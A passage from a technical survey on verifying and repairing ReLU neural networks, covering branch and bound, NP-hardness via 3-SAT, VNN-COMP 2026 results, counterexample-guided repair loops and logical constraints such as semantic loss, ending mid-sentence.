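Subtracting the lower line from the upper one cancels the $x$ and leaves ½, so the output must lie between −½ and ½. This is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. To prove that it never exceeds 0.1, the tool has to split the problem into two cases, depending on whether the first unit is active. If it is active, $x$ is at least 0, so the second unit is active too and the output is $x-x=0$. If it is inactive, both units output 0. These two cases prove the claim, although two units have four possible combinations of active and inactive.

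*Branch and bound* applies these steps repeatedly. The tool computes bounds for the region and stops if they prove the claim or if it finds a real violation. Otherwise it splits on a unit whose state is still undecided, or cuts the region in two, and treats each part the same way. Each split tightens the bounds on other units and may settle their states. Katz and colleagues, whose method combines linear programming with postponed splits, often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the rest.

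Their networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres. On eight simple test problems, none of four general-purpose SMT solvers solved more than two within four hours. The new tool solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Harder claims took far longer. One was that the score for "no conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, taking about 2.7 hours each on average, and timed out on the other four.

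### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed gaps in the argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The proof shows how to rewrite 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a question about a network.

A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then $1-a$ is the negation of $a$, and one ReLU unit is enough for a clause:

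$$\text{or}(a,b,c)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-a-b-c).$$

A clause's value is 0 if all three of its literals are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. Adding up these values gives a network whose output equals the number of clauses exactly when the input satisfies the formula. For $(A \text{ or } B \text{ or } C)$ and $(\text{not } A \text{ or } B \text{ or not } C)$, the input $A=0$, $B=1$, $C=1$ gives 2.

So far this works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, whereas a network accepts any real number. If every variable is ½, every clause adds up to 1½ and counts as true, so the network would report that any formula at all has a solution. The construction therefore needs a part that detects fractions. The one that Katz and colleagues used was meant to let through only values very close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets through everything in between. They replaced it with

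$$\text{bool}(x)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\tfrac12-x\bigr)+\text{ReLU}\bigl(x-\tfrac12\bigr)-\tfrac12,$$

which is 0 only when $x$ is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Now ask whether some input makes every such part output 0 while the clauses add up to their full number. The answer is yes exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that verified all ReLU networks quickly would therefore solve all 3-SAT formulas quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

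The proof also has to show that the problem is no harder than 3-SAT. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it, but did not explain why the guessed numbers should have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active and use linear programming for the rest. Their version shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units, because for any fixed limit on that number, the time needed grows only moderately with the rest of the problem.

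Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays just as hard when the network is simplified in other ways, either to a single hidden layer and a single output or to weights that take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). A small trained network can easily meet those conditions.

The SAT solvers in the previous section also face an NP-complete problem, but a symbolic generator solves only one instance in each round, for its current store. If the solver takes too long, the loop stops without an answer and without accepting an inconsistent candidate. A proof about a network has to cover all stores in advance. NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, and the networks people train might be much easier to verify.

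### What verification tools can settle

The best evidence on trained networks comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, whose regular track had 3,373 questions, each with a network, a claim and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. It runs branch and bound with straight-line bounds on graphics processors.

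The table gives a selection, with the winner's results. The parameters are the network's weights and constants. An approximate time limit is the average for the task.

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | about 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Disguised 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | about 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
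| Small images, seven hidden layers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | about 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including some on which the 2017 method had run out of time. Four tools settled every one of the disguised formulas, which have up to 100 variables and come from the same kind of construction as the hardness proof. So the hardness result doesn't prevent proofs about networks of this size.

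The table also shows that the number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. The largest network has 138 million, and the winner settled every question about it. Each of those questions concerns changes to the pixels of a single image. Most units probably stay active or stay inactive near that image, so few need splitting. The drone network has only 275 parameters, yet just two tools could prove any of the 68 true claims about it. Those claims cover whole ring-shaped regions of the states the drone can be in. Difficulty also depends on how a network is written. One set of questions came from a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function but leave more units undecided, which makes the same claim harder to prove.

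Some classifiers are hard to verify even though their builders trained them to be verifiable. For one benchmark, the organisers ran the winning tool for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about six such classifiers. It failed to settle 5% of the questions overall, and 14% of those about the worst network. The organisers then picked 60 questions, deliberately including many slow ones, and no tool in the competition settled more than 38 of them.

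The verdicts need some caution. Nobody knows most of the right answers in advance, so Ladner and colleagues accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. That rule exposed 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that an independent program can check, of the kind many SAT solvers already provide.

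A proof can also fail to account for rounding. Many tools model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs with limited precision. A generator chooses each token by comparing scores, so if two scores are almost equal, a rounding error can change the token and therefore the program. A proof about exact arithmetic would not cover that changed program.

### From a classifier to a generator

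None of the competition's claims resembles the consistency of a generator. Each example in the training data of Polgreen and colleagues holds up to 97 bits, and each program comes with ten examples. The number of possible inputs to the network is therefore

$$2^{10\times 97}=2^{970}\approx 10^{292}.$$

If the order of the examples doesn't matter, as it doesn't in the simple network, this falls to about $2^{948}$.

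There are too many inputs to try them all, but a proof may still be possible. ACAS Xu has infinitely many possible inputs, and the tools handle them in large regions. The generator is harder because consistency has to hold for every store that some program fits, and these stores are scattered over the whole input space. In the competition, the claims that cover a whole state space involve two to six inputs. With ten examples, this network has about a thousand, because it receives each number both bit by bit and as a decimal value. Interval bounds would settle few units at the start because every input has such a wide range. The bits must also be exactly 0 or 1, the restriction that made the 3-SAT construction hard.

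The other obstacle is stating the claim. In the competition, a claim combines linear inequalities about the network's outputs with "and" and "or". "The network writes this particular program" can take that form: at each position, the right token's score is higher than the other 49 scores. But there are about $10^{170}$ ways to fill 100 positions with 50 tokens, and the tool would also need information on which stores each program fails on.

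An engineer could try to attach an interpreter to the network, so that the combined system outputs "fits" or "fails" instead of a program. Something similar has worked on a smaller scale in a benchmark on power grids. Its conditions involve sines and cosines, which the specification language could not express, so the benchmark adds layers to the network that calculate how badly its answer violates each condition. An interpreter would be much more demanding, because it would have to run whatever program the network wrote on each of the ten stored inputs. It would have to handle all the shifts, comparisons and conditionals that the programming language allows, and each step would add more cases to split.

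Consistency is often impossible to prove because the network isn't consistent, and a violation may be easy to find. To look for one, one can run any program on ten inputs to get the correct answers, then give the resulting store to the network. At least one program fits this store, so a consistent network must write one that does. Running the network's program on the same ten inputs shows whether it fits. A single failure disproves consistency, and an ordinary trained generator will probably fail. Polgreen and colleagues clearly expected failures, since they included a rule for rounds in which no proposal fits the store.

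For very small problems, such as the intervals within 0 to 15, passing this test on every store would be a complete proof. Expanding the range to 0–31 increases the number of stores that fit some interval from about 2.6 million to about 606 billion.

### Why good average performance is not enough

If testing every store is impossible, testing a random sample can still give a limited statistical guarantee. Suppose a generator respects the store in $N$ independent random tests. If it failed on a fraction $p$ of stores, it would pass all the tests with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this probability to 5% gives $p\approx 3/N$, so after 1.5 million successes we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below two in a million. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such testing cannot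 rule out faulty behaviour by a network on inputs between those tested.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, use a framework that makes the difference precise. A *robust* requirement must hold for every case $d$ in a set $\mathcal{D}$, a *scenario* requirement for a finite selection of cases, and a *chance-constrained* requirement only with high probability. Let $g(\theta,d)\ge 0$ mean that the network with weights $\theta$ behaves correctly on case $d$. The strict requirement and the statistical one are then

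$$g(\theta,d)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } d\in\mathcal{D} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{d\sim P}\bigl[g(\theta,d)\ge 0\bigr]\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

Under suitable conditions, success on enough random scenarios supports the claim that a network rarely fails. Learning theory's results about how a trained network will do on new data are also of this kind, and they hold only for cases drawn from the distribution $P$. Consistency, however, requires that the network never fail on any input. If all $10^{292}$ inputs were equally likely, a failure rate of two in a million would still allow about $10^{286}$ failures.

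A verifier searches for inputs on which the latest candidate fails, rather than drawing them from $P$, so the store fills up with the generator's own mistakes. One benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how different a search can be from a test. Its designers hid counterexamples so that the usual quick method, which starts from some input and moves step by step towards a violation, would tend to miss them. A deliberately simple tool that relies on this method found none of them, while the winner found 45.

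Polgreen and colleagues chose their training examples to exercise every branch of the target program, and they note that networks work best on inputs like those they were trained on. A solver that only has to refute a candidate won't necessarily return such inputs. They therefore had the solver make random choices during its search, hoping the counterexamples would resemble the training data more closely, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a resemblance.

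Failures also cluster within a run. Suppose a deterministic generator violates one store in a million, and the loop reaches that store. The generator writes a program that fails on a stored counterexample, and the verifier may return that same counterexample. The store then stays the same, so the generator writes the same failing program in every later round. If either component chooses at random, the loop may escape, but the average failure rate still doesn't determine how long that will take.

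An engineer can measure how often complete runs of the loop succeed on a set of problems and use that rate to predict success on similar problems. The prediction holds only for the generator that was measured. Retraining the generator changes its candidates, which changes the counterexamples that the verifier finds and therefore the distribution of stores that the network receives.

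## Training or repairing a network until it obeys

A verifier can only confirm a property that a network already has. When it finds a violation, someone has to change the weights. Many researchers think the guarantee should come from this step, by training or editing the network until no counterexample remains. This suits cases where the network is itself the candidate, such as a controller, a classifier or a certificate, because the engineer needs only one good set of weights. Once the verifier has accepted those weights, it doesn't matter how often earlier attempts broke the same rule.

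A *Lyapunov function* is a simple example of such a candidate. It is a certificate of stability that assigns 0 to a system's resting point and a positive number to every other state, and the number must fall at every step. Suppose a system moves from $x$ to $-x/2$ at each step, and the candidate is a network with two units:

$$V(x)=a\,\text{ReLU}(x)+b\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

With $a=1$ and $b=3$, the value rises from 1 at $x=1$ to 1.5 at the next state, −½, so $x=1$ is a counterexample. Removing it requires $b/2<a$, and raising $a$ to 2 is enough. The verifier can then prove the certificate correct by checking that $b<2a$ for positive states and $a<2b$ for negative states.

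With two weights, we can read the correction off the counterexample. With thousands, training has to find it.

### Turning a counterexample into training data

A violating input needs a correct output before it can serve as a training example. *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, 2024) uses the permitted output closest to the one the network gave. In the paper's illustration, inputs of 0 or less must produce outputs of 0 or less, but a small network outputs 10 for the input −3. The closest permitted output is 0, so the method adds the pair (−3, 0) to the training data, along with other permitted points sampled nearby. It then trains a new network from fresh random weights, so only the data carry over from earlier rounds.

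The closest permitted output may still be a bad one. *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training* (Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) takes its labels from a slower controller that plans several steps ahead using a model of the vehicle. The network learns to imitate this controller in the states where the network went wrong. The method succeeded on 44 of 50 test problems with very small networks. However, the loop stops when a search by sampling and gradient descent finds no more violations within its budget, which does not prove that none remain.

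Sometimes no label is available. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, give the example of a rule that inputs below 10 must produce outputs below 10. If the network outputs 20 for the input 5, it violates the rule, but the rule doesn't determine the correct output. Their system then adds $\max(f(x)-10,\,0)$ to the loss, which pushes the output down until it reaches 10.

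### Why training can undo an earlier fix

A symbolic generator adds each counterexample to a formula that every later candidate must satisfy. Training a neural generator only moves its weights in a direction that reduces the loss, and a step that corrects the network on one counterexample may make it fail on another.

Suppose the last layer of a network computes a score by multiplying two *features* (the previous layer's outputs) by two weights and adding the results. One counterexample has features (1, 0) and must score at least 0. Another has features (1, 1) and must score at most −1. The weights start at (−1, 1), which breaks both requirements. Suppose we then correct one counterexample at a time, moving the weights the shortest distance that meets its requirement.

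| Correction | Weights | Score of (1, 0), at least 0 | Score of (1, 1), at most −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (−½, −½) | −½ | −1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, −½) | 0 | −½ |

Each correction breaks the other requirement. The error halves every two corrections but never reaches zero, although the weights (0, −1) would satisfy both requirements. If we add a safety margin by aiming for scores of 0.1 and −1.1, the weights meet the original requirements after finitely many corrections.

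A margin doesn't help when the gradient is zero. Suppose the network is $\text{ReLU}(wx)$ with $w=-1$, and its output at $x=1$ must be at least 1. The output is 0, and a small change in $w$ leaves it at 0. Gradient descent therefore never changes $w$, even though $w=1$ would meet the requirement.

The ordinary training data can also contradict the rule. Zavatteri and colleagues trained a network on human ratings to judge how appropriate a household robot's actions are. One of their rules required mopping the floor to be the least appropriate action when a child is within 0.6 metres. About 1.5% of the original data points violate that rule, so a network that fits the data perfectly would break it.

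These loops include checks for forgetting. Ouroboros tests each retrained network on the counterexamples from earlier rounds before calling the verifier, and trains it further if it fails. Wei and colleagues added this step because networks often reached the verifier without having learned the latest data. The loop in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) likewise continues as long as any stored starting state still leads to a violation. These tests catch inconsistent candidates but don't ensure that training will ever produce a consistent one.

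### How hard it is to fit the stored points

Some of the difficulty would remain even with a better training algorithm. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three threshold units (which output 0 or 1) can fit a given set of labeled points. Training ReLU networks is probably harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) cites a proof by Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow that it is complete for the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$. This class contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

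The polynomials arise because weights multiply each other. When the network $v\,\text{ReLU}(wx)$ is verified, for example, $v$ and $w$ are fixed, so the output is linear in the unknown $x$ once the unit is assumed active or inactive. In training, $x$ is fixed and the weights are unknown, so the output contains the product $vw$ when the unit is active. The products get longer with more layers. Wurm shows that these products alone are enough to cause the difficulty, since checking even a network without ReLU units is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete if the weights may vary within small ranges.

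These results concern a network of fixed size. Fitting finitely many points is easy if we can add units. For $n$ points on a line, a network with $n-1$ hidden ReLU units can pass through all of them by changing its slope at each point. Such a network fits every stored counterexample, as long as they don't contradict each other, but it may behave badly between the points. It also grows with the number of counterexamples, which makes it harder to verify.

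Repair requires more than fitting the stored counterexamples, because the new weights must work on every input. Wurm considers changing at most $k$ weights so that a network meets its specification. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem lies in $\Sigma_2^P$, one level above NP. Roughly, a solver would search for weights and solve a verification problem for each choice. If the weights can be any real numbers, the problem lies in a corresponding class above $\exists\mathbb{R}$. Both results are upper bounds on the difficulty, and Wurm only conjectures that repair is as hard as any problem in those classes. The distinction between real and finite-grid weights matters in practice because repair tools usually search over continuous weights and round at the end, and the rounded network may no longer meet the specification.

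### Does the loop end?

Suppose training always succeeded, so that every new network was correct on all stored counterexamples. The loop could still run forever, because a network usually has infinitely many possible inputs and infinitely many possible weights. Boetius and colleagues study exactly this situation. Let $g(\theta,x)\ge 0$ mean, as before, that the network with weights $\theta$ behaves correctly on input $x$, and let $J(\theta)$ measure what we want to keep small, such as the error on ordinary data or the change from the original weights. Repair is then the problem

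$$\text{minimise } J(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta,x)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } x\in X .$$

Each input gives one constraint, so there are usually infinitely many. The loop uses only the finite set it has stored. It finds the best weights under those constraints, uses the verifier to find the input where $g$ is smallest, and adds that input if $g$ is negative there. If the loop ends with the best weights under the stored constraints, those weights are also the best under the full set, because they satisfy every constraint and adding constraints can't make a better solution possible.

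Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear models. Suppose $X$ is a box or another bounded shape with flat sides. A function that is linear in $x$ takes its smallest value at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always a corner. A stored corner can't become a counterexample again, and there are only finitely many corners (a box with five inputs has 32).

The proof extends to a single ReLU unit, whose output is monotonic in each input. Its minimum over a box therefore also occurs at a corner, but other points may share that minimum, so the verifier has to choose the corner.

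With several units, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and move whenever the weights change. If $X$ is unbounded, it can move away forever. Boetius and colleagues prove this with a small network that has two outputs,

$$y_1=\text{ReLU}(\theta_1\theta_2), \qquad y_2=\text{ReLU}(\theta_1x+\theta_2).$$

The two outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real $x$, and $J$ is the first output. The weights (0, 1) solve the problem, with $y_1=0$ and $y_2=1$ everywhere. But the loop may instead choose (−1, 1), which makes the first output 0 and the second $\text{ReLU}(1-x)$. Both outputs are then 0 at $x=1$, the largest possible violation. After adding that input, the loop may choose (−1, 2), which fails at $x=2$, then (−1, 3), which fails at $x=3$, and so on. Each choice satisfies the constraint on every stored input and has the lowest possible $J$. The interval generator that proposed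 3–10, then 3–11, then 3–12 behaved in much the same way.

The loop may also fail to end on a bounded set if the verifier can return any counterexample rather than the worst one. Boetius and colleagues use the model $\theta-x$, whose only weight is $\theta$ and whose output must be at least 0 for all $x$ between 0 and 1. The correct answer is $\theta=1$, and the worst counterexample, $x=1$, leads there in one round. But the verifier may return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, then 1/3, and so on, approaching ½. If the loop always chooses the smallest $\theta$ that satisfies the counterexamples found so far, $\theta$ also approaches ½ instead of 1.

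Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends in the case that matters most in practice, where the ReLU network has several units, the set of inputs is bounded, and the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. No proof either way seems to have appeared since. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2023 paper when they warn that fine-tuning a network gives up any guarantee of termination or progress.

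The open question concerns weights that can grow without limit and constraints that the network can satisfy with zero margin. The loop must end if the weights instead stay within fixed bounds and training always achieves $g\ge\varepsilon$ on the stored inputs, for some fixed margin $\varepsilon$. Under these conditions, there is a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes $g$ by at most $Ld$. Since $g$ is negative at a new counterexample, that counterexample must be more than $\varepsilon/L$ away from every stored input. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart. The argument works for any counterexample, not just the worst one. In the single-weight example, a margin of 0.01 raises $\theta$ by more than 0.01 in each round, so the loop ends within 100 rounds.

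The limit is too high to be useful for larger problems. With five inputs between 0 and 1, $L=10$ and a margin of 0.01, it is about $10^{15}$ rounds. The argument also assumes that training reaches the margin on every stored point in every round. Gradient descent does not guarantee this, which is part of why it is hard to prove that the loop ends.

Infinite sets are also a problem for symbolic generators. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) uses an SMT solver to build simplified, finite models of systems with continuous state spaces. Its loop gives sound results for a broad class of systems, but is guaranteed to end only in special cases.

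### What the loops achieve in practice

The loop often ends even without a guarantee. Boetius and colleagues repaired image classifiers, collision-avoidance networks and several smaller models. They tried one verifier that returned the worst counterexample and another that stopped at the first it found. On the larger networks, repair with the worst counterexamples usually took fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that the second verifier was usually faster overall. The loop can run forever, as the sequence approaching ½ shows, but nothing like that seems to have hindered these experiments.

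Zavatteri and colleagues ran their loop on five small networks for the household robot, each with 54 to 100 hidden units. They tried two rules and three *learning rates*, which set how far the weights move in each training step. All 30 runs ended with a proof that the network obeys its rule, after 2 to 136 rounds. For the rule about children, the error on ordinary data hardly changed. Under the other rule, mopping near a person must never rate higher than mopping near an animal. One network learned this in 9 rounds at the highest learning rate but took 136 at the lowest. The slow run lasted more than 14 hours, including about 90 seconds of verification, and the error rose from 0.06 to 0.161.

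They acknowledge that the loop may run forever, but argue from learning theory that it ends with high probability. This argument is incomplete because the theory covers examples drawn from a fixed distribution, and counterexamples are not drawn from one. They leave a proof of convergence for later work.

Ouroboros trains networks with 1 to 13 inputs for components of computer systems. The table compares it with a loop that only adds counterexamples to the training data. "Compliance" is the score on data that test the specification.

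| Task | Ordinary training | Simple loop | Ouroboros | Compliance before and after | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how long a program needs a block of memory | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s | 23.2%, 100% | 86.0%, 87.6% |
| Estimating the size of a database query's result | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s | 1.6%, 100% | 88.9%, 88.0% |
| Predicting storage delays | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s | 1.9%, 100% | 96.1%, 97.7% |
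| Testing whether an item belongs to a set | 1 s | over 600 s | 474 s | 4.7%, 78.6% | 99.9%, 99.5% |

The last task's specification allows some errors, so its final network can pass verification without full compliance. Before repair, all four networks were right on at least 86% of ordinary test data, but three of them scored below 5% on the data that test the specification, and the other scored 23.2%. The repaired networks lost little or no accuracy, so violating the specification had added little to the original networks' accuracy in these tasks. Ouroboros saves time mainly by taking several counterexamples from different parts of the input space and sampling more training data around them.

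### Training on regions instead of points

A loop that trains on individual points can always miss a violation between them. *Art* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) trains the network on whole regions of inputs instead. It applies the interval arithmetic that verifiers use and feeds the result back into training.

The example is a warning system for a car. It receives the speed $v$ at which an object is approaching and the object's angle $\theta$, and scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". For speeds from 0 to 5 and angles from 0.5 to 2.5, "report" must score at least as high as "ignore". Interval arithmetic shows that, with the initial weights, "ignore" scores at most 11.875 higher than "report" in this region. Training uses this bound as the loss and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce it. A loss of 0 proves that the rule holds for every input in the region.

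The bound is loose, because the largest actual lead of "ignore" is 6.375. Splitting the speeds at 2.5 gives bounds of 5.625 and 9.375 for the two halves. Lin and colleagues therefore alternate between changing the weights and splitting regions. The loss covers every region at each step, so there is no growing store of points for the network to forget. But a step may still improve one region while worsening another, and the loss may settle above 0. Lin and colleagues report that the method produced collision-avoidance networks that provably meet their safety rules without losing accuracy.

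Wei and colleagues had less success with a penalty of this general kind. They trained a network to find records in a database of 145,000 keys. A penalty based on the verifier's bounds hadn't produced a verified network after 24 hours, while adding counterexamples to the training data produced one in 4 hours. This was a single comparison on a network with one input, where counterexamples are relatively easy to find, so the result might not carry over to other tasks.

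### Solving for the weights

We can avoid gradient descent if we change only one layer. In 2021 Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur described a method of *provable repair* that turns the search for new weights into a linear programme, which a standard solver can either solve or show to have no solution.

The example with two features shows how this works. Let the weights change from (−1, 1) to $(-1+\delta_1,\ 1+\delta_2)$. The features of both counterexamples are fixed numbers, so each requirement is a linear inequality:

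$$-1+\delta_1\ge 0, \qquad (-1+\delta_1)+(1+\delta_2)\le -1 .$$

We minimize the total change, $|\delta_1|+|\delta_2|$. To keep the problem linear, we replace each $|\delta_i|$ with a new variable $t_i$ and require $-t_i\le\delta_i\le t_i$. The first requirement gives $\delta_1\ge 1$. The second gives $\delta_2\le -1-\delta_1$, so $\delta_2$ is at most −2. The total change is therefore at least 3, and the weights (0, −1) achieve it. The solver finds these weights directly, while the alternating corrections only approached them.

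Suppose a third counterexample has features (1, 2) and must score at least 0. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 2), so its score is the average of theirs. If both are at least 0, the score of (1, 1) can't be −1. The solver reports that the inequalities have no solution, which corresponds to "unsat" from a symbolic generator. The proof covers only this layer with these features. Changing an earlier layer could give the three inputs different features, which might make a repair possible.

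Editing an earlier layer is harder because a change there can switch later units on or off, and the output is then no longer linear in the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur keep two copies of the network, an unedited one that determines which units are active and an edited one that computes the values. For a fixed input, the output is then linear in the weights of any one layer, so the same kind of linear programme applies. The result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and its output can jump. For example, if we edit a unit from $\text{ReLU}(x)$ so that it computes $x+1$ when active, it outputs 0 for every negative $x$ and more than 1 for every positive $x$.

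The method can also repair some infinite sets of inputs. The unedited copy divides the input space into pieces on which the same units are active, and these pieces stay the same during the repair. On each piece the output is linear in the input, so enforcing a linear requirement at the piece's finitely many corners enforces it throughout the piece. Boetius and colleagues note that the guarantee is limited to two-dimensional input spaces, which excludes the collision-avoidance networks because they have five inputs.

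Later methods relax some of these limits but often give up part of the guarantee. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) notes that provable repair works only for piecewise linear networks and for rules stated directly about the output. A rule such as "do not collide" is about what happens after the output, so the paper adds a model that predicts the consequences of an action. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small correction to its output for inputs in a region around a known input. If an attack falls outside every known region, the method may apply the wrong correction.

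Kresse and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by using a controller that divides a system's states into finitely many cells and takes one fixed action in each. The controller learns by gradient descent but is also an exact logic circuit, so an engineer can change the action in one cell without affecting any other.

The cell that needs changing may come well before the failure. A car about to hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop, so changing its last action wouldn't help. The repair procedure works backwards from the failure, one step at a time, until it finds a point from which some sequence of actions stays safe. It records the result as a constraint. Since two constraints may require different actions in the same cell, it looks for a controller that satisfies all the constraints found so far.

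This procedure restores most of what a symbolic generator offers. Kresse and colleagues prove that it ends and that any controller it certifies is safe for the number of steps checked, or permanently if the set of reachable states stops growing. If it searches every available action, it also finds a repair whenever one exists under its approximation of how the system moves. That approximation includes some states the real system can't reach, so a repair may exist for the real system even when the procedure finds none. The procedure repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks, including docking and driving.

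A linear programme could also edit a network that generates programs. For the simple network that Polgreen and colleagues describe, requiring a particular program for a particular store takes 4,900 linear inequalities on the weights of the last layer, 49 for each position. But the engineer could write those inequalities only after finding a program that fits the store, and would then not need the network's output. If the verifier refuted that program, the store would grow, and the edit would guarantee nothing about the network's output for the larger store.

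## Logical constraints in the loss function and the output layer

Repair changes a network's weights until its outputs satisfy a rule. Another approach is to write the rule as a logical formula about the outputs and build it into the loss function or the output layer. A *soft constraint* adds a penalty to the loss to discourage violations during training. A *hard constraint* adds a final layer that makes violations impossible, whatever the weights are. The methods below work when the output has a fixed size, such as a list of 24 yes-or-no labels or the two ends of an interval.

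### Penalties during training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define a penalty for networks that give each label a probability of being true. Imagine drawing every label independently with its own probability. *Semantic loss* is the negative logarithm of the chance that the result satisfies the formula. For a formula $\alpha$ and probabilities $p_i$ it is, up to a constant factor,

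$$L(\alpha,p)=-\log\sum_{y\,\models\,\alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,y_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,y_i=0}(1-p_i),$$

where the sum runs over the outputs $y$ that satisfy $\alpha$.

Take the formula "exactly one of two labels is true" and the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3.

| First label | Second label | Probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.24 | no |
| true | false | 0.56 | yes |
| false | true | 0.06 | yes |
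| false | false | 0.14 | no |

The allowed outputs have total probability 0.62, so the loss is $-\ln 0.62\approx 0.478$. Training lowers the loss by raising the first probability and reducing the second, and the loss reaches 0 when they are 1 and 0, respectively. It is also 0 when they are 0 and 1, because the formula does not specify which label is true, and only the ordinary loss on labeled data can determine that.

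Semantic loss handles only true-or-false outputs. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) translates formulas about real numbers into a loss. The requirement $s\le t$ becomes $\max(s-t,0)$, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. For "$x\ge 2$ or $x\le -2$", the output $x=1$ has a loss of $1\times 3=3$. The loss is 0 exactly when the formula is true, because a sum of non-negative terms is 0 only if every term is 0, and a product is 0 only if some factor is 0.

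Training with DL2 can resemble CEGIS. For each training input, an adversary searches nearby for an input that breaks the rule, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. But the adversary is a gradient search, which may miss violations, and DL2 doesn't store the ones it finds. Training can still greatly increase compliance. One rule required an image classifier to stay confident of the right answer when the pixels changed slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compliance rose from 0% to 99.95% and accuracy stayed at 92.18%. Another rule limited how fast the network's scores could change as the image changed. On pictures of clothing, compliance rose from 0% to 98.64%, but accuracy fell from 92.79% to 81.10%.

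A low loss does not guarantee that the network's output satisfies the formula, even on a training input. Suppose a formula forbids only the output in which ten labels are all true, and the network gives each label a probability of 0.6. The forbidden output has probability $0.6^{10}\approx 0.006$, so the semantic loss is also about 0.006. Yet a program that sets each label to true when its probability is above ½ will produce the forbidden output.

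Training reduces the loss only on the inputs it uses, so the loss isn't guaranteed to be low on a new input. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2, where the outputs had to avoid certain regions. The worst violation was 3.16 for an ordinary network and 3.70 for one trained with a penalty, so the penalty didn't help outside the training range.

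### Conditioning on the formula

Given the same probabilities, a hard constraint layer removes the 0.38 that falls on forbidden outputs, rather than penalising it, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.62. The two allowed outputs then have probabilities of $0.56/0.62\approx 0.90$ and $0.06/0.62\approx 0.10$, and the two forbidden outputs have a probability of exactly zero. An ordinary softmax over the four outputs could only make the forbidden probabilities small.

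Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, build such a layer for any formula over true-or-false labels. If $q(y\mid x)$ is the network's probability for output $y$ on input $x$, and $c(x,y)$ is 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise, the layer computes

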